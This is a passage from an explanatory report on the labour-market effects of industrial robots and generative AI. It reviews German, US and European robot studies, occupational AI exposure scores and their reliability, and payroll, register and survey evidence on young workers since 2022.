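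Almost all the new jobs were in business services such as information technology, cleaning and security. Dauth and colleagues think some of them may reflect outsourcing. If a car plant replaces its own cleaners with a contractor's, the statistics show lost factory jobs and new service jobs even though the work is the same. Nobody has measured how much of the German gain this explains.

People who already worked in German factories mostly kept their jobs. More exposure to robots made them more likely to stay with their original employer, often in a different occupation with better pay and less routine work. Those who had to leave had more trouble finding another factory job and lost earnings. The largest part of the adjustment fell on young people, who started their careers in services because factories were hiring fewer of them. Young men had similarly stayed out of Victorian bootmaking.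 Young Germans in exposed regions also became more likely to choose university over vocational training, so Dauth and colleagues think they may have gained in the long run.

### Why Germany and the United States differ

The effect of robots on jobs differed less between the United States and Germany in manufacturing than in other industries. If a little over a third of the American losses were in manufacturing, each robot eliminated about two American factory jobs, close to the German figure of 1.7. Dauth and colleagues, who compare the estimates differently, put German displacement at about half the American level. In other industries, exposed American zones lost about four jobs per robot, while German regions gained about two.

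Mass layoffs may account for part of this gap. A factory that dismisses hundreds of people at once also takes customers away from local shops and builders. German factories shrank mainly by hiring fewer young people, so most families kept their income, and Dauth and colleagues found no sign that robots caused mass layoffs. This explains why German services did not shrink, but not why they grew.

Several explanations have been proposed for why German employers kept their workers:

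- **Unions.** Dauth and colleagues found that factory losses were concentrated in regions where unions were weaker. This is the best-tested explanation, although regions with strong unions may differ in other ways, such as the size of their plants. They also suggest that the cost of dismissing people in Germany encouraged firms to move them to new tasks.
- **Scarce labour.** Ageing workforces explain much of why some countries installed more robots than others, but neither the American nor the German study tests whether they also explain why robots did less harm there.
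- **Retraining.** Retained workers did learn new jobs. However, *Training or Retiring?*, a summary of research on German regions, reports that robots increased participation in training in local services and not in manufacturing. Factory workers may have learned their new tasks without formal courses.
- **Trade.** In Germany, the gains in services came mainly from robots in car plants, and cars are a major German export. Dauth and colleagues think robots helped carmakers most because they could sell the extra output abroad. *Productive Robots and Industrial Employment* similarly links robots to better employment results in countries with strong national innovation systems, meaning the institutions that help firms use new technology, because those countries can sell more abroad.

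If trade explains much of Germany's result, other countries cannot all copy it. A German carmaker that uses robots to win sales from an Italian rival may save jobs in Bavaria and eliminate jobs in Turin, and a study of German regions would count only the jobs saved. Comparisons of individual firms show that robot adopters can also take sales and jobs from rivals in the same country.

### Firms that buy robots and their rivals

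Firms that buy robots usually hire more people afterwards. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2019) matched robot purchases to company records in Spain, *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) did the same in France, and a 2025 study by Acemoglu and colleagues did so in the Netherlands.

| Country | Firms that bought robots | Their rivals or the whole industry |
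|---|---|---|
| Spain | Output up 20–25% and jobs up 10% within four years | Other firms lose 10% of their jobs when robot users' share of sales goes from zero to half |
| France, 2010–2015 | Hours worked up 10.9% | Industry employment falls 3.2% when robot use rises by 20 percentage points |
| Netherlands, 2009–2020 | Output up 15% and jobs up 4% | Rivals' employment falls |

The figure for Spanish rivals comes from a VoxEU article, and the French hours and industry figures come from MIT News. In all three countries, workers' share of value added also fell at the firms that bought robots.

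An industry's employment can fall even while its firms with robots grow. In an invented furniture industry, ten firms each employ 100 people, and each person makes 10 chairs a month. Three firms buy robots, which raise output to 15 chairs per person. Those firms cut prices, win customers and hire 10 more people each. The other seven lose customers and each lets 10 people go, so the industry's employment falls from 1,000 to 960.

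| Group | Jobs before | Jobs after | Chairs before | Chairs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms with robots | 300 | 330 | 3,000 | 4,950 |
| Seven firms without | 700 | 630 | 7,000 | 6,300 |
| Industry | 1,000 | 960 | 10,000 | 11,250 |

People buy 12.5 per cent more chairs, but each chair now needs less labour on average, so 40 jobs disappear. A manager at one of the three growing firms could still truthfully say that robots created jobs there. Employment rose by 10 per cent at firms with robots and fell by 10 per cent at the others, so a researcher who used difference-in-differences would estimate a gain of 20 per cent, which wrongly includes the jobs lost at rival firms.

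In a sample of 55,390 French firms, only 598 bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but they employed 20 per cent of manufacturing workers. These firms grew while their rivals shrank, and Acemoglu and colleagues found a negative overall relationship between robots and employment. Industry totals leave out jobs created in other industries, so they cannot show a national loss.

Firms that buy robots also tend to be larger and more productive than other firms before they buy them. A factory that wins a big order may buy robots and hire people to fill it, and researchers could then attribute the new jobs to the robots. Koch and colleagues reweighted their sample to make the firms without robots more similar to the buyers, and the job gains remained. But reweighting can only correct for differences that appear in the records, and a new order usually appears there only after the firm has started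 to grow.

### Workers inside the firms

Workers whose tasks robots take over can be worse off even when their firm grows. The Dutch study followed 333,000 people who had worked in industry. After a firm adopted robots, real hourly pay was about 5.4 per cent lower for people in routine manual jobs and 3.4 per cent higher for everyone else. The routine manual workers were also less likely to stay in work and worked fewer hours.

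About half of this gap had other causes. Firms that would later buy robots already employed people with higher earning potential, especially in jobs that robots could not do. When Acemoglu and colleagues followed the same workers over time, the effects shrank to a loss of 1 per cent for manual workers and a gain of 1.5 per cent for the others. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had imported robots worth more than about €2,500 in total. A firm that bought its robots from a Dutch dealer would therefore count as a non-adopter, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

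When a firm bought robots, routine manual workers at rival firms also did worse, while their colleagues' pay rose, probably because demand for the colleagues' skills grew across the industry.

Studies that count all kinds of modern equipment, not just robots, find better outcomes for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues cite French research that found job gains even for unskilled production workers, and Finnish research that found no harm to low-skilled workers. Those measures include many machines that do not take over human tasks. Similarly, American commuting zones whose industries invested heavily in computers or machinery generally did not lose jobs as a result, and some estimates show gains.

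## Exposure scores: which occupations AI could affect

Economists could measure what robots did to jobs because factories had used them for decades. Generative AI, which produces text and code on request, spread through workplaces only after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Much of the research on it therefore starts from exposure scores, which rate how much AI could affect each occupation's tasks.

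### The 47 per cent estimate

The approach is older than ChatGPT. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that about 47 per cent of American employment was at high risk of computerisation, meaning that it was in occupations with a probability of computerisation above 70 per cent. They worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model on those labels and on official descriptions of how much dexterity, originality and social skill each job needs. They used the model to estimate the probability for each of 702 occupations.

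The model's scores did not always match its training labels. According to the American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence*, the researchers had labelled surveyors and judicial law clerks as automatable, but the model scored them at only 38 and 41 per cent. It scored restaurant servers, labelled as not automatable, at 94 per cent. The model may have corrected careless labels or made mistakes, and with only 70 labels it is hard to tell which.

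A larger problem was that Frey and Osborne gave every worker in an occupation the same score. In a 2016 OECD paper, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn instead used a survey in which individual workers described their tasks. Suppose bookkeeping scores 90 per cent, and of 100 bookkeepers, 20 only enter figures while 80 also advise clients. Frey and Osborne's method puts all 100 at high risk, while a count based on each person's tasks might include only the 20. Scoring jobs this way, Arntz and colleagues put the share at high risk at about 9 per cent, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries. They had started from Frey and Osborne's own probabilities, so the gap comes mainly from scoring individual jobs instead of whole occupations, not from a different view of the technology.

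Frey and Osborne thought the change might take a decade or two, and they did not estimate how many jobs employers would automate. American employment has grown by almost 20 million since 2013, so readers who took the paper to mean that half of all jobs would soon disappear have been wrong so far. Total employment is a poor test of the estimate, though, because employers may keep people in jobs that a machine could do, and new jobs can make up for lost ones.

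### From tasks to a score

Most later scores start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. A recent edition covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs. The most widely used score comes from a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues. For each task, human raters and the AI model GPT-4 judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering the quality of the work.

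A task that a language model can speed up on its own counts as 1. If the model would first need added software, such as a link to a company's customer records, the task counts as a half. All other tasks count as 0. In the simplest version, which gives every task the same weight,

exposure score = (directly exposed tasks + ½ × tasks exposed with added software) ÷ all tasks.

An occupation with ten tasks might have four that are directly exposed, four that are exposed with added software, and two that are not exposed. Its score would be (4 + ½ × 4) ÷ 10, or 0.6. This does not mean that AI could replace 60 per cent of the job. An occupation with six directly exposed tasks and four unexposed ones also scores 0.6, but its workers could use a chatbot for six tasks immediately, while workers in the first occupation could use one for only four until the added software was available.

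No evidence can establish that a half is the right credit, because it is a choice about how much weight to give software that may not exist yet. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, tested how much that choice matters. They also had seven openly available AI models rate every task again, on the assumption that AI could browse the web and use ordinary office programs. The table shows how many Americans work in occupations that score above 0.5.

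| Credit for tasks that need added software | Eloundou's 2023 ratings | Mouchel and colleagues' 2026 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The choice of credit changes the older count by a factor of more than 13. It also determines whether the newer ratings give a higher or lower count of exposed workers than the older ones.

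### Counting actual use

In March 2026, Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* introduced observed exposure, a score based on how people use the company's Claude AI models. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as feasible for AI and it appears in at least 100 sampled cases of work-related Claude use. Automating use, in which Claude does the task for the person, receives full weight, while complementary use, in which the person works through the task with Claude, receives half. Claude is used in both ways for most tasks, so their weights fall between a half and 1. Anthropic then averages the task scores according to the time workers spend on each task.

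Suppose the ten tasks in the earlier example take equal time, and that people regularly use Claude for five of the eight feasible ones. They hand over three of these completely and work through the other two with Claude. Observed exposure is (3 × 1 + 2 × ½) ÷ 10, or 0.4.

Computer programmers had the highest score, at about 75 per cent, while 30 per cent of workers were in occupations with a score of zero, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. Use lags well behind what is feasible, partly because of legal limits, missing software and the need for a person to check the result. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it.

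Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and asked, among other things, how much of their work AI could already do entirely by itself. Their estimates were typically higher than their occupation's observed exposure and lower than its theoretical exposure. People with at least 15 years of experience gave a share roughly 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year. The sample leans heavily towards people who already use AI a lot, and about 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing and mathematics, which employ 4 per cent of Americans.

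### An assembler, a customer service representative and a reporter

The next table compares three occupations. The Eloundou scores are rounded figures from three entries in Singulariki, an online encyclopedia of work: *Team Assemblers*, *Customer Service Representatives* and *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists*.

| Measure | Team assembler | Customer service representative | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
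| Eloundou, language model alone | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Eloundou, half credit for added software | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Eloundou, full credit for added software | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic's observed exposure | about 0.3 at most | 0.70 | below 0.47 |

In the last row, only the customer service figure of 70.1 per cent is a published score (Yanatma, 2026, *How AI will reshape work*). The other two entries are upper limits. Observed exposure counts only feasible tasks, which make up about three-tenths of an assembler's work, so an assembler's score can be at most about 30 per cent. Reporters are not among Anthropic's ten most exposed occupations, and the tenth scored 46.8 per cent, so reporters can score no higher than that (Nicastro, *Anthropic Finds Customer Service Reps Among Jobs Most Vulnerable to AI*).

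A chatbot alone does little for a customer service representative, probably because it cannot open the caller's account or change an order. With the right software, nearly every task is exposed. Businesses have evidently built much of that software, since Anthropic attributes the occupation's high score to growing traffic from programs that companies connect to Claude. The observed score is higher than the half-credit score. This can happen because an automated task that needs added software counts fully in the observed score but only half in the half-credit score.

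Reporters score higher than customer service representatives on the first two Eloundou measures but lower on observed use. Arts and media occupations as a group have a theoretical exposure of 83.7 per cent and an observed exposure of 19.2 per cent. People use Claude for reporters' tasks such as organising material, checking facts in reference works and writing columns. However, reporters' full-credit score is hard to take literally. A score that rounds to 1.0 implies that AI, with suitable software, could halve the time needed for nearly all of the 30 tasks O*NET lists, yet reporters' work includes interviewing people and observing events.

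Frey and Osborne gave assemblers a probability of automation of nearly 1.0 and customer service representatives about 0.6, but the newer scores rank customer service representatives higher. Frey and Osborne assessed computers and robots together, whereas the newer scores cover software that works with language. An assembler's low score therefore does not imply a low risk from robots, which have eliminated many American manual jobs. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) also found that exposure to generative AI was negatively correlated (−0.47) with an earlier measure of exposure to robots.

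Estimates of which workers are most exposed have also shifted towards the higher-paid. In Frey and Osborne's estimates, low-paid occupations had the highest risk. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) compared five newer measures and found that their average rises with wages, but only moderately (correlation 0.30). In Anthropic's data, the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47 per cent more than those with no exposure.

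### From exposure to job loss

An exposure score leaves out customer demand, which decided whether jobs grew or shrank in the textile, steel and car industries that Bessen studied. Suppose AI halves the time needed for tasks that take up 60 per cent of a job, and the price falls by 30 per cent, in line with the labour saved. Employment then rises by about 20 per cent if the price elasticity of demand is 1.5 and falls by about 16 per cent if it is 0.5, although the exposure score is the same in both cases.

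Scores also treat a job as a list of separate tasks. TechEquity, an advocacy group, reviewed 28 widely cited publications in *AI & Jobs* and objected that tasks within a job often depend on one another. The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb formalised this in a 2025 paper with an "O-ring" model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a report has four steps. If a worker gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, the whole report is right about 66 per cent of the time. If AI does one step perfectly and the worker uses the time saved to get the other three right 95 per cent of the time, the figure rises to about 86 per cent. Each of the worker's remaining steps now matters more, because a mistake in it is more likely to spoil a report that would otherwise be right. In a model like this, employment may not fall until AI has taken over every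 task in the job.

The effect of exposure also depends on which tasks remain. Other research that Anthropic cites suggests that high average exposure reduces demand for labour, but less so when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, since workers can spend more time on the others. David Autor and Neil Thompson stress the expertise that the remaining tasks require. If AI takes over the routine part of a job, the people who can do the difficult part may become more valuable, but if it takes over the difficult part, more people can do what is left and pay may fall.

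*How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) notes that observed exposure measures task coverage, not hours. Employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent between 4.1 and 6.3 per cent of their working hours using generative AI from late 2024 to mid-2026. A score of 70 per cent for customer service representatives is therefore compatible with AI doing a much smaller share of their work.

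*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, points out that the theoretical scores leave out cost. In the task model, firms use a machine only if it is cheaper than a person, and the price of AI depends on how much text it has to process. Anthropic found that conversations about work in the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as much processing as those in the lowest-paid third. The extra cost may still be small compared with the wages for that work, but the scores can't be used to tell which tasks this is true for.

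Legal responsibility can also keep a person in a job after AI has taken over most of the work. A language model could prepare a drug refill in seconds, but a pharmacist might still have to approve it. Lawyers have to represent their clients in court. Rules like these protect some jobs more than others, and governments can change them. An AI classifier judged that a person was still necessary in 96 per cent of Claude conversations about settling customers' complaints, although it was assessing ability, not legal requirements.

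Many scores also describe AI as it was in early 2023. Mouchel and colleagues note that researchers still used the 2023 ratings in employment studies in 2026. Since those ratings were made, companies have released AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. In Anthropic's June 2026 data, people who wrote a blog post with Claude in a chat typically went back and forth 13 times, while those who used its agent for programmers typically gave a single instruction. AI may come to complete tasks that it once only helped with, and the old scores would not reflect the change.

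In Mouchel and colleagues' newer ratings, after an adjustment for actual Claude use, the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and for market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. Other scores fell, including those for court reporters, from 0.96 to 0.21, and paediatricians, from 0.48 to 0.05. The newer method gives more weight to the part of a task that takes the most time, which for a doctor is often seeing the patient, so the lower score doesn't mean AI became worse at paediatrics. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) instead scores tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts. That may be a better guide to future systems than a judgement about one past model.

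### How well the scores agree and predict

Scores based on expert or AI judgement tend to agree. Edlich and Slok report correlations between 0.78 and 0.87 among three of them, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.83 between a language-model score and an older index of AI exposure. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the scores draw on the same O*NET descriptions and could share the same errors. Anthropic's observed exposure correlates less closely with the others, at 0.55 to 0.65, but even these figures overstate its independence because Anthropic uses the Eloundou ratings to decide which tasks can count.

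The results also depend on the rater. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three leading AI models the same instructions and tasks. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57 per cent. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* also compared three AI raters and found that they ranked occupations in much the same order, though individual occupations could receive different scores. Rankings are therefore safer to use than estimates of the percentage of jobs exposed.

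Several of the most cited studies rely on AI companies for their data. TechEquity found that 13 of the 28 publications it reviewed reported or predicted significant job displacement, and that more than half of those 13 had used an AI model to judge what AI could do. Anthropic sells Claude, the product whose use it measures. It might gain from showing that Claude can do a great deal of work or from showing that this has done little harm, so the direction of any bias is unclear. A more definite problem is that Claude's users are not typical workers. When Mouchel and colleagues adjusted their ratings to match Claude use, the best-paid fifth of workers went from 3.9 to 4.9 times as exposed as the lowest-paid fifth. They recommend the unadjusted ratings for measuring what AI can do.

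The scores predict who uses AI moderately well. Edlich and Slok cite a 2026 survey by Alexander Bick and colleagues, in which existing measures explained about half of the variation in AI use between workers. Mouchel and colleagues tested the Eloundou rating on pairs of tasks, one that people use Claude for and one that they do not. The rating ranked the right task higher about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Among tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as feasible, the figure was only 54 per cent. The rating is good at ruling out tasks such as lifting boxes, but it is little help in predicting which office tasks people will hand over to AI first.

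Evidence that the scores predict job losses is weaker. Anthropic found that for every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projected employment growth for 2024 to 2034 was 0.6 points lower. The Eloundou score alone showed no such relationship. According to Anthropic, the government's past projections have added little predictive value beyond extending existing trends. Anthropic also cites an earlier estimate that about a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable to moving abroad. A decade later, most of those jobs had healthy employment growth.

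Studies of employment since 2022 usually sort workers by these scores, so the choice of score can change their results. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. When Yin and colleagues estimated the effect of exposure on employment across American counties, they found a statistically significant loss using one AI model's ratings and a small, statistically insignificant gain using another's.

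## Payroll, register and survey data since 2022

To learn what has happened to jobs, researchers have to match exposure scores to employment data. Several teams have done this for the years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using company payrolls, government registers and surveys. Most find that total employment has held up but that young people in highly exposed occupations have fallen behind. They disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

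### American payroll records

ADP, a payroll company, serves firms that employ over 26 million Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. It ranks occupations by Eloundou exposure score and divides them into five groups.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent overall and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed group of occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no sign of general job loss from AI. Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If the exposed jobs had also grown by 10 per cent, they would have ended at 110 per cent of their starting level. They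 ended at 89 per cent, so

shortfall = 1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 19 per cent.

The next table applies these figures to 100 young workers, 57 of whom started in the two most exposed groups.

| Occupations | November 2022 | June 2026 | June 2026 if exposed jobs had kept pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | 57 | 51 | 63 |
| Three less exposed groups | 43 | 47 | 47 |
| All | 100 | 98 | 110 |

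The 19 per cent is the gap between 51 and 63, or 12 jobs for every 100 young workers in 2022, while the net job loss for the age group was 2. Treating the 12 as jobs lost assumes that the less exposed jobs would have grown as fast if the exposed ones had kept pace. Some young people who could not find work in an exposed occupation may have gone into a less exposed one. Each of them widens the gap twice, by lowering employment in the exposed group and raising it in the other, as the jobs that robots moved from Ashby to Colne did.

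Earlier versions of the study reported declines of 13 and then 16 per cent. Those figures came from a statistical model that adjusts for events at individual firms, so comparing them with the 19 per cent exaggerates how fast the gap has grown. Measured by the current method, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Young people became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this decline was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, while hiring rates diverged after 2022. Newcomers also bore most of the adjustment in Victorian bootmaking and in German factories. However, hiring has slowed across the American economy, which would hurt young people more in exposed occupations even without AI. Many jobs in those occupations require a degree, so they depend more on recruits in their early twenties.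 Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the slowdown doesn't fully explain the gap, because they found a similar one in occupations with few graduates and among workers aged 18 to 21.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on Claude to separate automating use from complementary use. For 22–25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of automating use, which is a typical difference between occupations. Complementary use had no significant association with employment growth in this age group, but among workers in their forties it was associated with growth about 2 points higher. They consider this their most direct evidence that AI is involved, since higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce such a pattern. But the comparison is between occupations, and people may hand over whole tasks to AI mainly in routine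 jobs, where employers might have cut back on hiring anyway.

Real base pay differed little between more and less exposed occupations, so employers seem to have adjusted hiring much more than pay. Base pay excludes bonuses, commissions and company shares, which are largest in some of the most exposed occupations.

### Earlier trends, education and the sample

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as early warning signs, not estimates of AI's effect, partly because exposed and less exposed occupations were already on different paths before ChatGPT. In a sample that goes back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, because office work could continue during the pandemic. Their relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points.

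The first 13 points of that fall brought the exposed occupations roughly back to where they had been before the pandemic boom by November 2022. The fall then continued for more than three years, adding another 17 points. A return to normal should have stopped at the old level, so the pandemic boom is a poor explanation for the recent decline, though this does not rule out other lasting changes that affect educated young people.

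Education is the most serious alternative explanation. The next table shows how far employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed group fell behind that in the least exposed group between November 2022 and June 2026, after adjusting for differences between occupations.

| Adjustment | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
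| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Adjusting for the share of graduates removes half to two-thirds of the gap, and only one of the four figures in the last two rows is statistically significant, even by a lenient test. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn at college, this adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. But if young graduates are struggling for another reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the unadjusted figure overstates AI's effect.

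The data cannot fully separate the effect of education from that of AI exposure, because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35 per cent graduates. In occupations where over 70 per cent of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell and exposure made little difference. In occupations where fewer than 30 per cent do, employment fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed, and this pattern extended to workers up to the age of 30. Education therefore cannot explain all of these changes, but the findings for graduate jobs on their own give only weak support to the view that AI is responsible.

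The adjustment for interest rates changes little, but it is not a strong test. American rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect on office work. Studies of remote work disagree. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakened considerably once they accounted for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could, using payrolls and workers' ages instead of online professional profiles and seniority labels, and found that the link remained.

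The firms in the sample also tend to be larger than those in the economy as a whole, with too many manufacturers and wholesalers and too few shops and restaurants. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey. From 2022 to 2024, young people in the most exposed occupations fell behind by 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but by only 2.2 points in the survey, and the survey estimate's margin of error includes zero.

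The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23.1 points in the payrolls and 21.3 in the survey. They conflict on education, health and public administration, where exposed young workers were 7.4 points behind in the payrolls but 24.5 points ahead in the survey. The Census Bureau's revision of its population estimates for 2024 may explain part of this conflict. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also note that some jobs may have moved to firms outside their sample. The 19 per cent is therefore best read as a figure for the ADP firms, and multiplying it by the number of young Americans in exposed jobs would not give a national total.

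### Government records in the United States and Sweden

Government records cover many more employers. In *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Tucker (2026) used quarterly figures by industry, state and age. According to Meng and Chen, Tucker found that employment of 22–24-year-olds in the most exposed industries had fallen by 12.4 per cent relative to less exposed ones by mid-2025, and attributed up to a quarter of this to monetary policy. Tucker also found that hiring had slowed.

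The result, based on official data, supports the direction of the ADP findings but measures something different. Tucker ranked industries in each state, and an exposed industry such as banking also employs cleaners and security guards. Meng and Chen note that similar relative declines among young workers occurred around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before generative AI. Such declines can therefore happen without AI, although the American economy was not in a comparable slump in 2025.

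Sweden's central bank began to raise interest rates in April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT. In *Same Storm, Different Boats*, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) used this gap to separate the effects of the two events on job advertisements. They analysed 4.6 million advertisements posted on the country's largest recruitment site between January 2020 and February 2026. Once interest rates began to rise, advertisements fell at all levels of exposure to AI. In the most exposed quarter of occupations, they fell by about 12 per cent more than in other occupations after the rate rise, and by about another 6 per cent after ChatGPT's release, though this further difference could be due to chance.

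Lodefalk and colleagues conclude that higher interest rates explain the general fall in vacancies better than AI does. The evidence on the extra fall in occupations exposed to AI is less settled. When they replaced their own exposure index with the Eloundou scores, more of that extra fall came after ChatGPT's release. Among occupations that people cannot do from home, vacancies in the most exposed jobs fell by about a fifth relative to others after the release, but occupations suited to remote work showed no such effect.

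The same study used monthly records of everyone employed in Sweden to compare more and less exposed jobs at the same employer. This removes the influence of anything that affects all of an employer's staff equally, such as a lost contract. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 5.5 per cent relative to less exposed ones. The decline was 4.9 per cent among workers aged 26 to 30, while employment of people over 50 rose by 1.3 per cent. Total employment stayed broadly stable. Most of the fall among the youngest came from 2024 onwards, so their average decline over the whole period since ChatGPT's release was 1 per cent.

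These difference-in-differences estimates failed the usual check, because employment in more and less exposed jobs had not moved in parallel before ChatGPT in any age group. In the two youngest groups, employment in the more exposed jobs had been rising relative to the less exposed ones, so extending the old trend would make the later fall look larger. Lodefalk and colleagues could not see which employers used AI. They also point out that Swedish law gives employers a reason to dismiss their newest staff first, so job cuts tend to fall on the young whatever their cause.

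The Swedish result also conflicts with research on Finland by Antti Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen, who used the same method and found no effect on young workers. Finnish employers could buy the same chatbots, so the availability of AI alone does not seem enough to reduce young people's employment.

### Danish workers who use chatbots

The studies above infer AI's effect from people's occupations. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) instead uses a survey that asked workers in Denmark whether they used AI chatbots. About 25,000 people in 11 highly exposed occupations, at 7,000 workplaces, answered in late 2024. The national statistics office ran the survey, so the researchers could link each answer to monthly government records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

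Chatbot users earned more than comparable non-users, by about 9 per cent where the employer encouraged chatbots and 4 per cent where it did not. They had earned that much more before ChatGPT existed, so the chatbots did not cause the difference. Difference-in-differences estimates show no change in users' pay or recorded hours after ChatGPT, and they rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent in either direction. The 2025 version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects larger than 1 per cent. Daily users and people who saved more than an hour a day also saw no effect.

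Humlum and Vestergaard also found no change in total hours or in rates of hiring and leaving at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, compared with those that did not. Young people's employment fell in several exposed Danish occupations, much as in the United States, but no faster where employers encouraged chatbots.

More than three-quarters of the fall in the share of workers aged 22 to 25 since October 2022 had causes other than employers encouraging chatbot use. The share had fallen by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8 per cent. Encouragement lowered it by at most 0.33 points in the workplaces where it occurred, which were about 43 per cent of the total, so the largest possible overall effect is 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points.

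| Study | Comparison | Latest data | Result for the youngest workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, United States | More and less exposed occupations at ADP firms | June 2026 | 19% shortfall |
| Tucker, United States | More and less exposed industries in each state | Mid-2025 | 12.4% relative decline |
| Lodefalk and colleagues, Sweden | More and less exposed jobs at the same employer | First half of 2025 | 5.5% relative decline |
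| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark | Workplaces that do and do not encourage chatbots | December 2024 | No effect found |

The Danish study is the only one in the table that observes AI use, but its comparison group included AI users too. About 41 per cent of workers used chatbots even where their employer did not encourage it. If every employer in an occupation stopped hiring juniors because it expected AI to do their work, the study would find no difference between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and the rest. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as one possible cause of the decline, along with the wider economy.

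They argue that effects on non-users must be small, because the 11 occupations kept a steady 20 per cent of all Danish hours and 99.5 per cent of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their pay. Neither fact rules out a shift of jobs from younger to older workers within those occupations. The records also stop in December 2024, while the American gap kept widening into 2026, and the survey covered chatbots but not agents that can finish long tasks alone.

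#### Customer support staff and journalists

The 11 occupations include customer support specialists and journalists. The next table gives chatbot users' own reports of what they gained.

| Measure | Customer support | Journalists | All 11 occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who save any time | 72% | 67% | 76% |
| Users who save over an hour on days of use | 12% | 11% | 16% |
| Users who report better work | 57% | 39% | 53% |
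| Time saved, as a share of users' working hours | 3.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

In customer support, Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on pay, total employment or young people's share of jobs. The margins of error for single occupations are wide, so they could have missed a moderate effect. The evidence on journalists is thinner. Humlum and Vestergaard report no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, but the charts with separate estimates label only ten, leaving out journalists. Only 325 people in the 2024 survey were registered as journalists.

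It is also unclear how far young people's employment fell in customer support and journalism. The paper includes customer support in one list of declining occupations and journalists in another, while software developers appear in both. A hiring freeze would affect the two occupations very differently, because in October 2022, 24 per cent of Danish customer support specialists were aged 22 to 25, compared with under 6 per cent of journalists.

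#### New tasks and new occupations

The survey also gives unusually direct evidence on the reinstatement effect. Among chatbot users whose employers took no initiative on chatbots, 8 per cent said AI had brought them entirely new tasks. The share was about 17 per cent where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them or offered training. Two coders sorted the workers' descriptions of the new AI-related tasks. About 42 per cent of the tasks involved producing material with AI, 35 per cent checking its output or its compliance with rules, and 26 per cent fitting it into existing work.

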